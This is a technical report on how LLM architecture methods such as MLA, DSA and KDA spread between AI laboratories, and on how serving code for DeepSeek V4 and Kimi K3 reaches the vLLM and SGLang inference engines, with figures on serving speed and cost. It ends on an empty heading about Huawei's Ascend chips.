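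Muon had been treating each matrix that expands the compressed vectors as a single unit, although its parts belong to different heads. When the engineers split these matrices by head, so that each head could learn at its own scale, the scores rose to 51.8 and 36.7. Z.ai says this matches grouped-query attention, although both scores are still slightly lower.

Z.ai also changed the attention heads. When a model with MLA generates text, each head compares vectors of 576 numbers, rather than 128 with grouped-query attention, so MLA needs more arithmetic, although it saves memory. DeepSeek had chosen 128 heads to suit Nvidia's H800 chip. Z.ai considered that number wrong for other hardware, and it also wanted GLM-5 to run on seven Chinese chip platforms. It cut the number of heads by a third and made each one longer, which kept the amount of computation the same in training and reduced it in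 generation.

Before adopting DSA, Z.ai compared several ways to reduce the computation attention requires. It modified an older model with 9 billion parameters and tested it on RULER, which measures how well a model finds and uses information in long texts. At 128,000 tokens, the original model scored 75.3. Using a sliding window in every other layer reduced the score to 44.9, and Gated DeltaNet in half the layers reduced it to 64.0. The best alternative, which used a search to choose the layers that kept full attention, scored 69.6. Z.ai then added DSA to another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, which after further training scored only 0.35 points below its unmodified version at the same length.

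These tests favour DSA, but the comparison is unequal because Z.ai used different starting models. Its description of DSA as "lossless by construction" is also too strong, because a token that attends to only 2,048 positions can miss something in the others. In Z.ai's tests at 128,000 tokens, GLM-5's base model scored higher with DSA than without it on one question-answering test (86.0 against 79.7) and lower on another (63.0 against 66.3).

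Adding DSA to GLM-5 itself took little training. After a short warm-up for the indexer, Z.ai needed 20 billion tokens to adapt the model, about a fiftieth of what DeepSeek had used and less than 0.1 per cent of GLM-5's total training. DeepSeek may have trained for longer than necessary, but Z.ai could start from a procedure that DeepSeek had shown to work and then find out how much of it was needed.

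### How long adoption took

The table gives the time from a method's first publication to the release of another laboratory's model that uses it.

| Method | First published | Adopter | Release | Lag | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLA | DeepSeek, May 2024 | Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | 14 months | Adopter's report |
| MLA | DeepSeek, May 2024 | Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 19 months | Third-party listing |
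| DSA | DeepSeek, September 2025 | GLM-5 (Z.ai) | February 2026 | 4 to 5 months | Adopter's report |
| DSA | DeepSeek, September 2025 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 13 months | Adopter's model card |
| KDA | Moonshot, October 2025 | GLM-5.3-Flash (Z.ai) | August 2026 | 10 months | Outside analysis |
| Constrained hyper-connections | DeepSeek, December 2025 | GLM-5.3-Flash (Z.ai) | August 2026 | 8 months | Outside analysis |
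| LatentMoE | Nvidia, January 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 6 months | Adopter's report |

Some of these dates are debatable. Moonshot used MLA before Kimi K2, in Kimi-VL, a smaller model for text and images from April 2025. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) shows that Kimi-VL stores the same 576 numbers per token. Counting Kimi-VL as the first adoption would shorten Moonshot's lag to 11 months. Nvidia had already described LatentMoE in a 2025 report on Nemotron 3, so that lag may be slightly longer than six months.

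The evidence for Mistral is the weakest. Mistral (2025) describes Large 3 as a mixture of experts with 675 billion parameters. The specification site ApX lists 61 layers, vectors of 7,168 numbers, 128 heads and a compressed vector of 512, all the same as in DeepSeek-V3. Mistral uses half as many experts, each twice as wide, and activates four instead of DeepSeek's eight, so the total and active sizes of these experts are the same in both models. So many matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, but the matching figures come from a third party rather than from Mistral.

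The design of Kimi K3 is strong evidence that Moonshot adopted the published LatentMoE method. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), uses the name "Stable LatentMoE" for its version. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*, K3 compresses vectors from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 for most of its experts but keeps them at full size for the shared experts, as Elango and colleagues did. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka considers the method essentially the same as the one in Nemotron 3 Ultra.

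The oldest method has the longest lags in the table, but this does not show that adoption is getting faster. A method published in December 2025 cannot yet have a lag of 19 months, and slower adopters of the newer methods may still be training their models. The table also leaves out laboratories that tried a method and rejected it.

How a method fits into existing models probably explains more. A laboratory can add DSA to a trained MLA model, and Z.ai did so within five months. Moonshot took 13 months to release a model with DSA, but it released the weights of K3.1 Pro only 100 days after those of K3. Raschka reports that Moonshot kept all 69 KDA layers and changed the other 24 from MLA to DSA. It could do this partly because it already used MLA, and DeepSeek had built DSA to work with MLA. Hyper-connections and LatentMoE change every layer's connections or experts, so a laboratory would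 normally choose them before training.

The laboratory that invents an architecture can take almost as long as its rivals to use it in a large model. Moonshot published KDA with a small model in October 2025 and took nine months to release K3, its first very large model with the method. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash followed about a month later, so Z.ai must have settled on KDA well before K3 came out. Because Moonshot had published KDA early, it was the only company with a large KDA model for just that month, although K3 is nearly nine times the size of GLM-5.3-Flash.

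### What a working model adds to a paper

Many methods work in small experiments but fail in large models. Hyper-connections improved results from the beginning, but training became unstable when DeepSeek trained a larger model for thousands of steps. A strong released model shows that a method works at full scale, and others can check the developer's claims about quality. After DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp, independent testers ran it on long texts that DeepSeek had not used, and on one of these tests it scored four points higher than its predecessor. Z.ai's engineers cite the model's unchanged performance as proof that most attention in long texts is redundant.

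Testers can often do this without the weights, through a paid interface. The weights and code matter more for details that a report describes ambiguously, and DeepSeek published code for V3.2 specifically to settle such questions. The configuration file also reveals design choices that would otherwise take many experiments to find. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) analyzes K3's configuration and shows that the model has full attention in every fourth layer and in the last one, the same pattern as Kimi Linear. A rival laboratory can start with that ratio instead of testing many others.

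Exact settings are less useful to a rival whose circumstances differ. Z.ai had DeepSeek's published head sizes but changed them to suit its own chips. Mistral appears to have kept DeepSeek's attention settings and changed the experts. A laboratory that copies everything saves the most work, but it also accepts choices that the original developer made for its own hardware and training data.

Laboratories can also test their own models against released ones. GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3 both use extra layers to guess several tokens ahead. The main model checks these guesses together, which speeds up generation. DeepSeek trained one such layer. Z.ai trained three with shared weights and compared the result with DeepSeek-V3.2 on its private prompts. GLM-5 accepted an average of 2.76 tokens at a time, compared with 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Z.ai needed access to the internals of the generation process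 to measure this, which customers of a paid interface usually don't have.

Elango and colleagues similarly used the architecture and training settings of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, an open model, for their smaller experiments. They used the dimensions of another, Alibaba's Qwen3, to calculate where serving delays arise. A new method is easier to judge when it starts from a design others know, because its gains are less likely to come from a weak baseline.

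Some of these advantages may shrink as AI models get better at turning descriptions into working programs. In its K3 announcement (Kimi, 2026), Moonshot reports that an early version of the model did most of the team's work on optimising kernels. If a model can write good code from a paper, rivals will gain less from the original code, though they will still need evidence that the method works at scale.

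### How much the weights themselves contributed

The table shows that laboratories use each other's methods, but it is much harder to establish whether they would have done so without the weights. DeepSeek published the paper, code and weights for DSA at about the same time, and Moonshot did the same for KDA, so nobody can separate the effects of the three by looking at the dates. Z.ai ran its DSA experiments on its own models, so it may have needed only the formula, the training procedure and confidence in DeepSeek's results.

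The history of Muon shows how far a method can spread without a model. Keller Jordan and colleagues published it in 2024 as a blog post and code, which is how Arcee's engineers still cite it in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). An optimiser usually adjusts each weight according to its recent gradients, which indicate how changing it would affect the model's error. For the large matrices inside a network, Muon first collects recent gradients into a matrix *M* and then evens out its directions:

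$$M = U \Sigma V^\top \quad \longrightarrow \quad U V^\top$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ records how strong each direction is. Removing it prevents a few strong directions from dominating the rest. Jordan tested the idea on small language models that anyone could train cheaply, so others could check it without downloading a finished model.

Publishing weights would have done little to spread Muon, because an optimiser acts only during training. Engineers would struggle to tell from the finished weights which optimiser the developer had used, and an inference engine needs no code for it. Moonshot showed in early 2025 that Muon worked for larger language models, and trained the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 with a modified version. Z.ai used Muon for GLM-4.5, which came out in the same month as K2, so Z.ai cannot have waited for K2 to prove that it worked. Moonshot's earlier paper and the small model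 released with it may have helped to persuade Z.ai. Muon began to spread without open weights, but open models probably gave later adopters more confidence.

Architectures can spread through papers too. ByteDance's hyper-connections reached DeepSeek this way, although DeepSeek took about 15 months to publish its more stable version. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* identifies Gated DeltaNet in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8, and that method came from a research paper with code rather than from a leading model. Moonshot could also have learned most of what it needed about LatentMoE from Nvidia's paper, which includes experiments with more than a trillion training tokens.

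People also carry methods between organisations. Songlin Yang was first author on the paper that introduced Gated DeltaNet and later co-wrote *Kimi Linear*, whose method extends Gated DeltaNet. Moonshot may have gained practical knowledge from Yang that is not in the earlier paper. Engineers also change employers, talk at conferences and answer questions on public forums. Much of this leaves no record, so an outsider who sees a published paper followed by a similar model can easily give the paper too much credit.

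Sometimes two laboratories develop the same idea independently. In the same week of February 2025, DeepSeek and Moonshot each published a method in which tokens attend only to selected blocks of earlier text. Neither had time to copy the other's paper. Both were trying to reduce the computation that long texts require, using similar chips and the same earlier research.

Moonshot's training method for K3 is harder to classify. Moonshot describes "Per-Head Muon", which optimises attention heads independently. Z.ai had described a very similar change in February, five months earlier. Moonshot's engineers may have read about it in Z.ai's report. But they also train MLA models with Muon, so they could have run into the same problem and found the same solution themselves. Moonshot gives no source for the idea in its announcement.

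Closed models leave the largest gap in the evidence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the full architectures of their leading models, so outsiders cannot tell whether those models use MLA or DSA. Their engineers can read every open release and may have adopted some of these methods within weeks, or invented something similar years earlier and kept it secret. The table includes only adopters that published enough for others to notice. The lags therefore measure only how quickly methods spread among laboratories that release their models. The companies with the strongest models could adopt the methods much faster or not need them at all.

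## How serving code enters shared inference engines

Inference engines need new code for each new kind of attention. DeepSeek V4, released on 24 April 2026 as V4-Pro (1.6 trillion parameters) and V4-Flash (285 billion), needed a lot of it. Both models mix several kinds of attention, so the developers of vLLM and SGLang had to write new memory management as well as new kernels.

### DeepSeek V4 from early access to merge

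The work usually begins before the release, since nobody can write and test code for such a model in a day. In April 2025 DeepSeek promised to coordinate with outside developers before each launch so that they could support new models well from day 0. Both engines' developers thank DeepSeek for its help with V4 but don't say when they first saw the code or weights. LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* refers only to a "Day-0 collaboration".

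The process Moonshot followed for Kimi K3 three months later is better documented. According to vLLM (2026), Moonshot shared the architecture before it published the weights, and a few partner companies tested the unreleased code. Moonshot and vLLM's developers both had to approve each partner, to keep the weights from circulating widely.

The engine first needs a model definition, a program that implements the architecture using the engine's own components. For V4, the hardest part was the KV cache. Most layers compress it, some to about 1/4 of its normal length and others to about 1/128, and they also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. The server must also store unfinished groups of tokens until they are large enough to compress. vLLM's developers defined a block as 256 token positions in every compressed layer, so a block holds 64 entries in some layers and 2 in others. They treated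 the unfinished groups as a kind of sliding window, which let existing code save them and move them between machines. With these choices, all the cache entries fit into three sizes of memory page.

SGLang's developers solved much the same problem with a different system, ShadowRadix, which keeps one index of token positions and maps each position to separate stores for the different kinds of entry.

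Both teams also had to connect the model to fast kernels. They could use FlashMLA, DeepSeek's own attention kernel, but V4 also performs many small operations that spend most of their time reading and writing memory. vLLM's developers fused some of these into single kernels to avoid extra reads and writes. SGLang's developers wrote a kernel that picks the 512 best compressed entries from as many as 256,000, because a simple selection method could take longer than the attention step that follows.

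Number formats required further work. DeepSeek published V4's expert weights in a 4-bit format, which saves memory, but its fastest kernels need Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips. SGLang's instructions for the older H200 chip use a copy of V4-Flash that the project converted to 8 bits.

The engine must also format conversations correctly. A chat template converts messages into the exact token format the model was trained on, including special markers for each speaker and tool. Parsers then separate the model's output into reasoning, answers and tool calls. vLLM has V4-specific code for these steps, which operators turn on with three settings. Formatting or parsing mistakes rarely crash the server, but they can make a good model perform badly.

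vLLM's developers first offered V4 through a separate Docker image, a package that contains the engine and everything it needs to run. The code reached the main version three days after the model's release. On GitHub, ivanium (2026), in *[Feat] DeepSeek V4 Rebased*, opened the pull request, a proposal to merge the changes, on 25 April and named 11 co-authors. Of 202 automatic checks, 197 passed. A maintainer merged the code on 27 April, with the explanation that the failures had nothing to do with it.

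The public discussion is short for such a large change. One reviewer asked why the code needed two functions for choosing how to run 4-bit experts, one of them just for OpenAI's gpt-oss. The form's test plan and test results sections contain only the standard instructions. Most of the checking probably happened earlier, among the people who wrote the code.

Day-0 support can therefore come before the merge and well before a normal engine release. SGLang's developers did the same with V4.1, the successor DeepSeek published in September. According to SGLang's *DeepSeek-V4.1*, the ordinary installation could not run the Flash model, so users needed a preview image.

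Much of the work on V4 came after launch. vLLM's developers still planned a kernel that combines expert computation with communication between chips, and another for prefill. PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek V4 on GB300 with SGLang* (2026) lists later changes to SGLang, including faster hyper-connections, a second version of the cache compression and fixes for bugs that had made large deployments unstable. Support for AMD's chips grew on a side branch of SGLang. SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* (2026) counts 31 performance pull requests there in the first 26 days.

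### Who maintains vLLM and SGLang

SGLang, like vLLM, grew out of university research. Ant Open Source's *The Community Stories of vLLM and SGLang* (2025) traces both to students of Ion Stoica at Berkeley, with Ying Sheng of Stanford also working on SGLang. The investment firm a16z gave grants to core developers of both projects, starting with vLLM's in August 2023, and the Chinese fund ZhenFund donated to vLLM in 2024. Both projects have since come to depend on companies that pay engineers to contribute. By 2025, vLLM relied heavily on Red Hat, while SGLang's core contributors came from xAI, Skywork, Oracle and LinkedIn. About a third of vLLM's contributors and half of SGLang's were in China.

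By 2026, vLLM and SGLang also each had a company closely tied to them. vLLM's developers say that Inferact, which says it aims to grow vLLM, made V4 support possible. The SGLang team that worked on K3 is at RadixArk, which also supplied the chips and engineering support for V4. Nvidia wrote several of the fastest K3 kernels for both engines.

vLLM had 1,969 contributors by December 2025, but that number says little about who could add support for a model like V4. If Inferact or Nvidia moved its engineers to other work, users would still have the code, and anyone could continue to develop it. They might struggle to replace the people who understand the cache manager or can write kernels for the newest chips.

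Smaller contributors can wait a long time for a review. Soon after V4 was merged, the GitHub user tonyliu312 warned that vLLM produced gibberish on the DGX Spark, a small Nvidia computer, because the standard build lacked native kernels for its chip. They had already written a fix, but a first-time contributor needs a maintainer to approve the full tests. A larger effort for this family of chips, by jasl (2026), in *[New Model][Nvidia] Add SM12x support for DeepSeek V4 Flash with essential fixes*, began in early May. By June it had grown to 109 commits (separate sets of changes) and was still open.

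Some of this delay is not the maintainers' fault. Each added chip or model gives them more code to test whenever something else changes, and contributors can now produce code faster with AI. In a later V4 pull request, zyongye (2026) disclosed using Claude Code and, following the project's rules, confirmed reviewing every changed line. Even after that review, someone else has to decide whether the change belongs in vLLM.

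Launch dates make serving code harder to write because the laboratory may still be changing the model while volunteers and partner companies work on the code. vLLM's developers proposed that Moonshot announce K3 first and publish the weights later. Moonshot agreed, announcing the model in mid-July 2026 and releasing the weights on 27 July, which gave the engine developers a final version to test against. Other laboratories could easily do the same, but a few days are not enough for features as complicated as K3's cache, which the two teams had worked on together before the announcement.

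### DeepSeek's libraries and its own engine

DeepSeek's internal engine began as a copy of an early version of vLLM, probably from 2023 or early 2024. DeepSeek's engineers then changed it heavily to suit the company's models and computers. In February 2025 the company published some of the components in a series of daily releases, which it described in *open infra index*.

FlashMLA, DeepSeek's kernel for Nvidia's Hopper chips, computes multi-head latent attention during decode. It reads the cache in blocks of 64 tokens, following the paged design that Kwon and colleagues introduced in vLLM. DeepSeek built its kernel around that idea and then gave the kernel to vLLM's developers.

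When the experts in a mixture-of-experts model are on different chips, DeepEP sends each token's vector to the chips with the chosen experts and collects the results. DeepGEMM provides fast matrix multiplication in 8-bit formats, including for experts that receive different numbers of tokens.

EPLB, the expert parallel load balancer, spreads work more evenly across chips when some experts are busier than others. If one chip receives twice as many tokens as the rest, the others have to wait for it. EPLB uses recent traffic to work out a better placement for the experts, and can put extra copies of the busiest ones on other chips.

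Red Hat's engineers moved quickly to adopt these libraries, and by March 2025 they had published a plan to integrate them into vLLM (Goin, Shaw and colleagues, 2025, *How we optimized vLLM for DeepSeek-R1*). In the forum discussion *Will vLLM follow-up DeepSeek's inference system*, an automated answer said that vLLM's second-quarter roadmap had a heading for DeepSeek-specific improvements, and a maintainer confirmed that the main work was nearly complete. By December, vLLM used DeepGEMM by default and offered DeepEP and EPLB's methods as options (vLLM, 2025). It had also adopted DeepSeek's technique of splitting a batch in two, so that one half can compute while the other communicates.

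In April 2025 DeepSeek considered publishing its whole engine but decided instead to contribute separate features and share its optimisations with existing projects. DeepSeek said the code had moved too far from vLLM, was too specialised to extend easily, and depended on internal tools, such as those for managing clusters of chips. It also said that, as "a small research team", it did not have time to maintain a large open project.

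On 20 October 2026, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the engine behind its production services. Riley (2026) reports in *DeepSeek open-sources DeepInfer, the inference framework behind its production services* that the first version runs only one model, V4.1-Flash, on Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Huawei's Ascend 950. DeepSeek withheld the code for cache management and load balancing because that code still depends on internal systems, but explained how both work in a blog post. Operators must also arrange for prefill and decode to run on separate machines, although most of the engine code for this is in place.

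The original obstacles therefore remained, but DeepSeek got around them by publishing only part of a system and supporting very few configurations. An engine for one model does not need to be easy to extend, and it takes less work to maintain than vLLM, which has to run models from many laboratories. DeepSeek may also have had more staff by then, but the reasons it gave for the release were benefits such as lower computing costs and energy use.

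DeepInfer did not fill an urgent gap either, because LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day‑0 Support for DeepSeek‑V4.1* (2026) had announced support for the model nearly six weeks earlier. The smallest deployment that DeepSeek describes as efficient uses 128 chips, which rules out many potential users. DeepInfer may matter more as code that other engine developers can read and borrow from. For example, it includes a method that DeepSeek says nearly halves the computation for prefill.

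DeepSeek has promised to publish the inference code for its future models in DeepInfer, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek announces open-sourcing inference framework DeepInfer to reduce compute costs, energy consumption* (2026). This would give vLLM and SGLang a working reference for each new design. But if DeepSeek's engineers shift their effort to DeepInfer, the maintainers of vLLM and SGLang could have to do more of the upstreaming themselves.

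### Moonshot's kernels and its work on vLLM

The libraries Moonshot released with Kimi K3 resemble those DeepSeek released in 2025. FlashKDA is a fast kernel for Kimi Delta Attention, as FlashMLA is for MLA. MoonEP, like DeepEP, handles communication between experts. Open Source For You's *Moonshot AI Open Sources MoonEP Parallelism Library* (2026) describes it as a way to remove uneven loads in both training and inference. Moonshot released MoonEP under the MIT licence in late July 2026, so K3's stricter terms do not apply to it.

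Only MoonEP was new, however. FlashKDA had been public since at least April, and flash-linear-attention, a shared library of attention kernels, had included an earlier implementation of KDA since October 2025, according to the news list in *fla core*. FlashKDA plugs into that library, so a laboratory that already used the library and had a Hopper chip or newer could switch to the faster kernel with little extra work.

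Moonshot also contributed an initial version of the K3 model code and a method for prefix caching directly to vLLM. Prefix caching lets a server reuse earlier work when a new request begins with the same text as an old one. AI agents constantly send such requests, because each new step usually repeats the conversation so far. With ordinary attention, the server can keep the keys and values up to the point where the texts diverge. But a KDA layer overwrites its fixed-size memory with every token, so the server can return to an earlier point only if it saved a copy there.

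With K3 on eight chips, each copy of the KDA memory takes about 54 megabytes per chip, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026). The MLA layers need only 27 kilobytes per token, so one copy takes as much space as their cache for about 2,000 tokens. vLLM previously stored this kind of memory in large blocks and could reuse it only at the end of a block, so two requests could share almost all of their text and still reuse nothing. The new code lets vLLM save and find a copy partway through a block.

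FlashKDA, a kernel for Moonshot's model, improved after people outside the company began to work on it. vLLM's developers adapted it to more chips, and an independent programmer, Shikhar Mishra, published a faster version for Nvidia's H100. Within a day, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the developers had tested Mishra's changes on newer chips, refined them and added them to the engine.

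### What the next laboratory inherits

A paper gives another laboratory the formula for a method. Once code for the method is merged into a shared inference engine, the laboratory can also use kernels that engineers have tested on real chips and a cache manager that handles the method, and hosting companies already run the code on their servers. The laboratory may still need to write a new model definition and chat template, but these take much less effort than a new attention system.

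SGLang needed much more new code to serve Kimi K3 than to serve the previous generation, Kimi K2.5. K2.5 used MLA, DeepSeek's attention method, in every layer and closely resembled models that SGLang already supported, so most of the existing code worked. Moonshot thus benefited from the work others had done to serve MLA. K3 introduced KDA, a new way of connecting layers and a different expert design, and SGLang's developers had to rebuild much of the system. None of their existing mixture-of-experts kernels worked without changes.

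Even so, K3 benefited from code written for DeepSeek V4. V4's sliding windows had already forced vLLM's developers to decide which parts of the cache to keep for later reuse. In pull request 43447, they added a policy that saves certain data only at regular intervals, such as every 32,000 tokens, and at the end of each prompt. They extended the policy to KDA in pull request 45845, in time for K3's release. Saving every 32,000 tokens over a million tokens requires about 32 copies of the KDA memory, which take up 1.7 gigabytes per chip, compared with about 27 gigabytes for the MLA cache.

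vLLM also recommends DeepGEMM and DeepEP for some K3 deployments, and both engines use DSpark, DeepSeek's method for guessing several tokens ahead. The two teams each trained their own small model to make the guesses for K3, another case of duplicated work.

Code that others wrote for a competitor's model has also been used to train a DeepSeek model. Z.ai's GLM-5 adopted DeepSeek Sparse Attention, and Slime, a framework for reinforcement learning, provided kernels for GLM-5. LMSYS's developers later adapted those kernels to train DeepSeek V4.

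The cache code for K3 should help later hybrid models in the same way. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash also uses KDA, so nobody had to invent prefix caching for it. Chip companies can also benefit from a popular kernel. Moore Threads' *FlashKDA Compatibility Wrapper (flash_kda)* describes a package with the same name and commands as FlashKDA, which lets programs written for Moonshot's kernel run on Moore Threads chips.

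### Pressure towards familiar designs

Inherited code makes some designs easier to support than others. A laboratory that chooses MLA or KDA can expect good support soon after launch, while one that chooses an unfamiliar kind of attention needs engineers, early access for maintainers or help from a chip company. Moonshot had all of these for K3. A small laboratory might reasonably choose a slightly worse design that vLLM already runs well.

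Kernels can also be limited to particular dimensions. vLLM's V4 attention code for Blackwell works with 64 or 128 query heads and rejects larger numbers. FlashMLA requires a multiple of 128 on Blackwell, so even a model with exactly 128 heads runs into problems when they are split among eight chips, with only 16 on each. SGLang's developers avoid rewriting the kernel by adding dummy heads and discarding their results. They say this adds very little time because the chip spends most of its time waiting for the cache anyway.

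An unsupported detail can make a model run more slowly. K3's experts use an activation function (a simple formula applied to each number inside the network) that vLLM's fast 4-bit kernels did not support, so the engine would have used slower code. The developers added the function before launch. For a less important model, they might have left it for later.

Nobody knows how strong this pressure is, because laboratories usually do not publish the designs they reject for lack of engine support. Large laboratories do not seem to feel very constrained by it, given the number of new attention methods in 2025 and 2026. Moonshot built K3 around several features that the engines did not yet support, but both engines could run the model on the day its weights came out.

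### When hosts run a model incorrectly

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can serve it badly, sometimes without noticing. The gibberish on the DGX Spark was obvious, but an error in an early version of SGLang's code for K3 was harder to see. The code used a slightly wrong formula for some values, so the model's stored memory gradually drifted from what it should have been, while every output looked correct. SGLang's developers found the mistake before release, but a host that makes its own private changes might miss a similar one.

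Tool use often reveals subtler errors. K3 sometimes writes a tool call in a form that vLLM's parser can't handle, and the application receives an empty list of tool calls. This can happen even on a server that passes simple tests, so vLLM's developers recommend that operators test with their own traffic and retry when the list comes back empty.

A host that follows the published code can still give different results from the developer's service. With V4.1-Flash, users can set how much the model reasons before it answers. According to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, "high" means 75 out of 100 on DeepSeek's own service but 50 in DeepSeek's open-source code, which vLLM follows. Somebody who compared the two at "high" might wrongly conclude that the host had damaged the model. DeepSeek later released deepseek-recipe alongside DeepInfer to convert requests and answers as its own service does.

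Moonshot responded with a vendor verifier, which it first published for Kimi K2 in 2025. The verifier sends the same requests to different hosts and to Moonshot's own service. It compares how often the model calls a tool and checks whether those calls have the required format. Moonshot published the results for each host, which helped customers choose between them and gave hosts a reason to fix their errors. For K3, vendor verification was among the final checks before Moonshot released the weights.

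Small differences are hard to detect this way. If Moonshot's service produces a valid tool request 99 per cent of the time and a host's does so 98 per cent of the time, a test with 100 requests would typically produce one failure against two, which could easily be chance. With 4,000 requests, the expected failures are 40 and 80, which is a clear difference. But the host could switch to a more heavily compressed copy of the model the next day, so Moonshot or the host's customers would have to repeat the test regularly.

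## What shared serving code changes in speed, cost and choice of chips

When DeepSeek published its serving libraries in February 2025, it also reported how fast its own service ran, so outsiders could test whether the published code was enough to match that speed. SGLang's developers tried this on 96 Nvidia H100 chips and reported their results in early May.

### Matching DeepSeek's own service

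The SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes running DeepSeek-V3 on 12 servers with 8 chips each. Some servers handled only prefill and others only decode. The team spread the experts over many chips and used DeepSeek's DeepEP, DeepGEMM and EPLB. With 2,000-token prompts, a prefill server processed 52,300 input tokens per second and a decode server produced 22,300 output tokens per second. The team measured each phase separately, assuming the other caused no delay.

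On the same chips, the new setup was up to 3.3 times as fast in prefill and up to 5.2 times as fast in decode as SGLang's older method, which split the model among groups of 16 chips. Much of the decode gain came from larger batches. Each chip held fewer experts, which left memory for the caches of four times as many requests. A host with only 16 chips could download the same code but could not spread the experts this widely.

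DeepSeek's published rates of 73,700 input and 14,800 output tokens per second per node are not directly comparable with SGLang's, so DeepSeek's higher input rate and lower output rate don't show which system is faster. DeepSeek's input figure includes tokens reused through prefix caching. Without them, the rate was 32,206. Both DeepSeek figures come from live traffic, whereas SGLang's come from a controlled test. DeepSeek's output figure is for requests with an average of almost 5,000 tokens in the cache, about two and a half times as many as in SGLang's test, and having more tokens in the cache slows decode.

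DeepSeek had also published measurements from controlled tests, which allow a fairer comparison. With prompts of about 4,000 tokens, SGLang was 20 per cent slower than DeepSeek in prefill, or about 5 per cent slower when the SGLang team simulated a perfectly even load on the experts. In decode it was 6.6 per cent slower, although the team only simulated DeepSeek's method of guessing several tokens ahead. DeepSeek's prefill was about twice as fast in the test as in its live service, so SGLang would probably be slower in real use too.

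The team put the cost at $0.20 per million output tokens. This matches a price of about $2 per chip-hour, since 8 chips would then cost $16 an hour and produce 80 million tokens in that time. But that figure covers only the decode nodes. At the same chip price, prefill costs about $0.085 per million input tokens, so a request with 2,000 input and 1,000 output tokens would cost about $0.37 per million output tokens. The service would also have been slow, with users waiting two to five seconds for the first token and then receiving about ten tokens per second.

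### DeepSeek V4 Pro over 43 days

*DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) follows a later model, V4-Pro, from its release in April 2026. The SemiAnalysis team tested it with publicly available software and settings, however well or badly these worked, so the results show roughly what an ordinary host could have achieved at each point.

| Chip | Engine | First days | Later |
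|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 and B300 | vLLM, SGLang | Worked with the published 4-bit expert weights | Large gains within weeks |
| Nvidia B200 and B300 | TensorRT-LLM | Faulty | Strongest with large batches |
| AMD MI355X | SGLang | 1 to 2 tokens per second per user | More than 100 times the throughput by day 26 |
| AMD MI355X | ATOM (AMD's own) | One request at a time | Up to 512 requests at once |
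| AMD MI355X | vLLM | No working setup found | Far behind vLLM on Nvidia chips |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Huawei's own software | Worked, with published benchmarks | DeepSeek's production code in December (for V4.1-Flash) |

On the MI355X, SGLang at first used general-purpose PyTorch operations wherever it lacked a suitable kernel. AMD's engineers replaced nearly all of them, and their first set of changes brought the largest percentage gain. Another large gain came when the chip could use the 4-bit expert weights, which take half as long to read as the 8-bit copy it had needed before. New kernels for attention and for hyper-connections, which run in every layer, brought further gains.

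The improvement was so large mainly because the starting point was so poor. The later tests also included up to 1,024 simultaneous requests, which extended the measurements to much higher throughput. The comparison with Nvidia's older H200 is more informative. The MI355X had been unusable in production a few weeks earlier, but it now overtook the H200 in some settings. A host with AMD chips still had to choose its engine carefully, because AMD's progress on SGLang did little to improve vLLM.

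Nvidia's chips started from a much better position. On the B200, vLLM's throughput rose from about 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens per second per megawatt between launch and 5 June, with each user receiving 50 tokens per second. The megawatt includes the data centre's overheads. Shan and colleagues attribute the gain to software alone, including better scheduling, spreading the experts across more chips and kernels that process many 4-bit experts together.

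One of these kernels, MegaMoE, came from DeepSeek. Ordinary code sends tokens to all the experts, waits, performs one step of the computation for all of them and waits again. MegaMoE divides the experts into groups, so some can compute while tokens for others are still travelling between chips. With MegaMoE and a different division of the experts, SGLang's throughput on the B300 tripled in less than a week.

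At about 2.17 kilowatts per chip, the B200's throughput rose from about 650 to 1,085 tokens per second. If a chip costs $4 an hour and is always busy, the cost per million tokens falls from $1.71 to $1.02. The $4 is an assumption, but the saving is 40 per cent at any hourly price, as long as that price is the same before and after the gain. At half load, both costs double. SemiAnalysis' rate does not separate input from output tokens, so these costs are not comparable with SGLang's $0.20.

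### The TensorRT-LLM fault

TensorRT-LLM is Nvidia's inference engine, and its code is public. Its kernel for hyper-connections was written for token vectors of 4,096 numbers, the size V4-Flash uses, but V4-Pro's vectors have 7,168. At first a built-in check stopped the engine with an error message. Nvidia's engineers later removed the check without making the kernel work for the larger size.

The engine then ran V4-Pro without crashing, but for more than a week its default settings corrupted the vectors inside the model and produced invalid text. Operators could avoid this by turning the kernel off, if they knew it was the cause. SemiAnalysis' engineers traced the problem to the fixed size nine days after the model's release. They submitted a correction, which Nvidia approved a few days later.

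Public code let outsiders find the cause of the bad text and write the fix themselves. Users of a closed engine could also have noticed the bad text, but they would have had to wait for Nvidia to find the cause. Public code did not prevent the fault or lead anyone to notice it quickly. Comparing a few answers with those from vLLM, which already ran the model correctly, would probably have revealed it on the first day.

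Shan and colleagues conclude that vLLM and SGLang will always support new models before engines like TensorRT-LLM do. One launch is weak evidence that this will always happen, especially since DeepSeek had worked with both projects beforehand.

### DeepSeek's code for Huawei's Ascend chips

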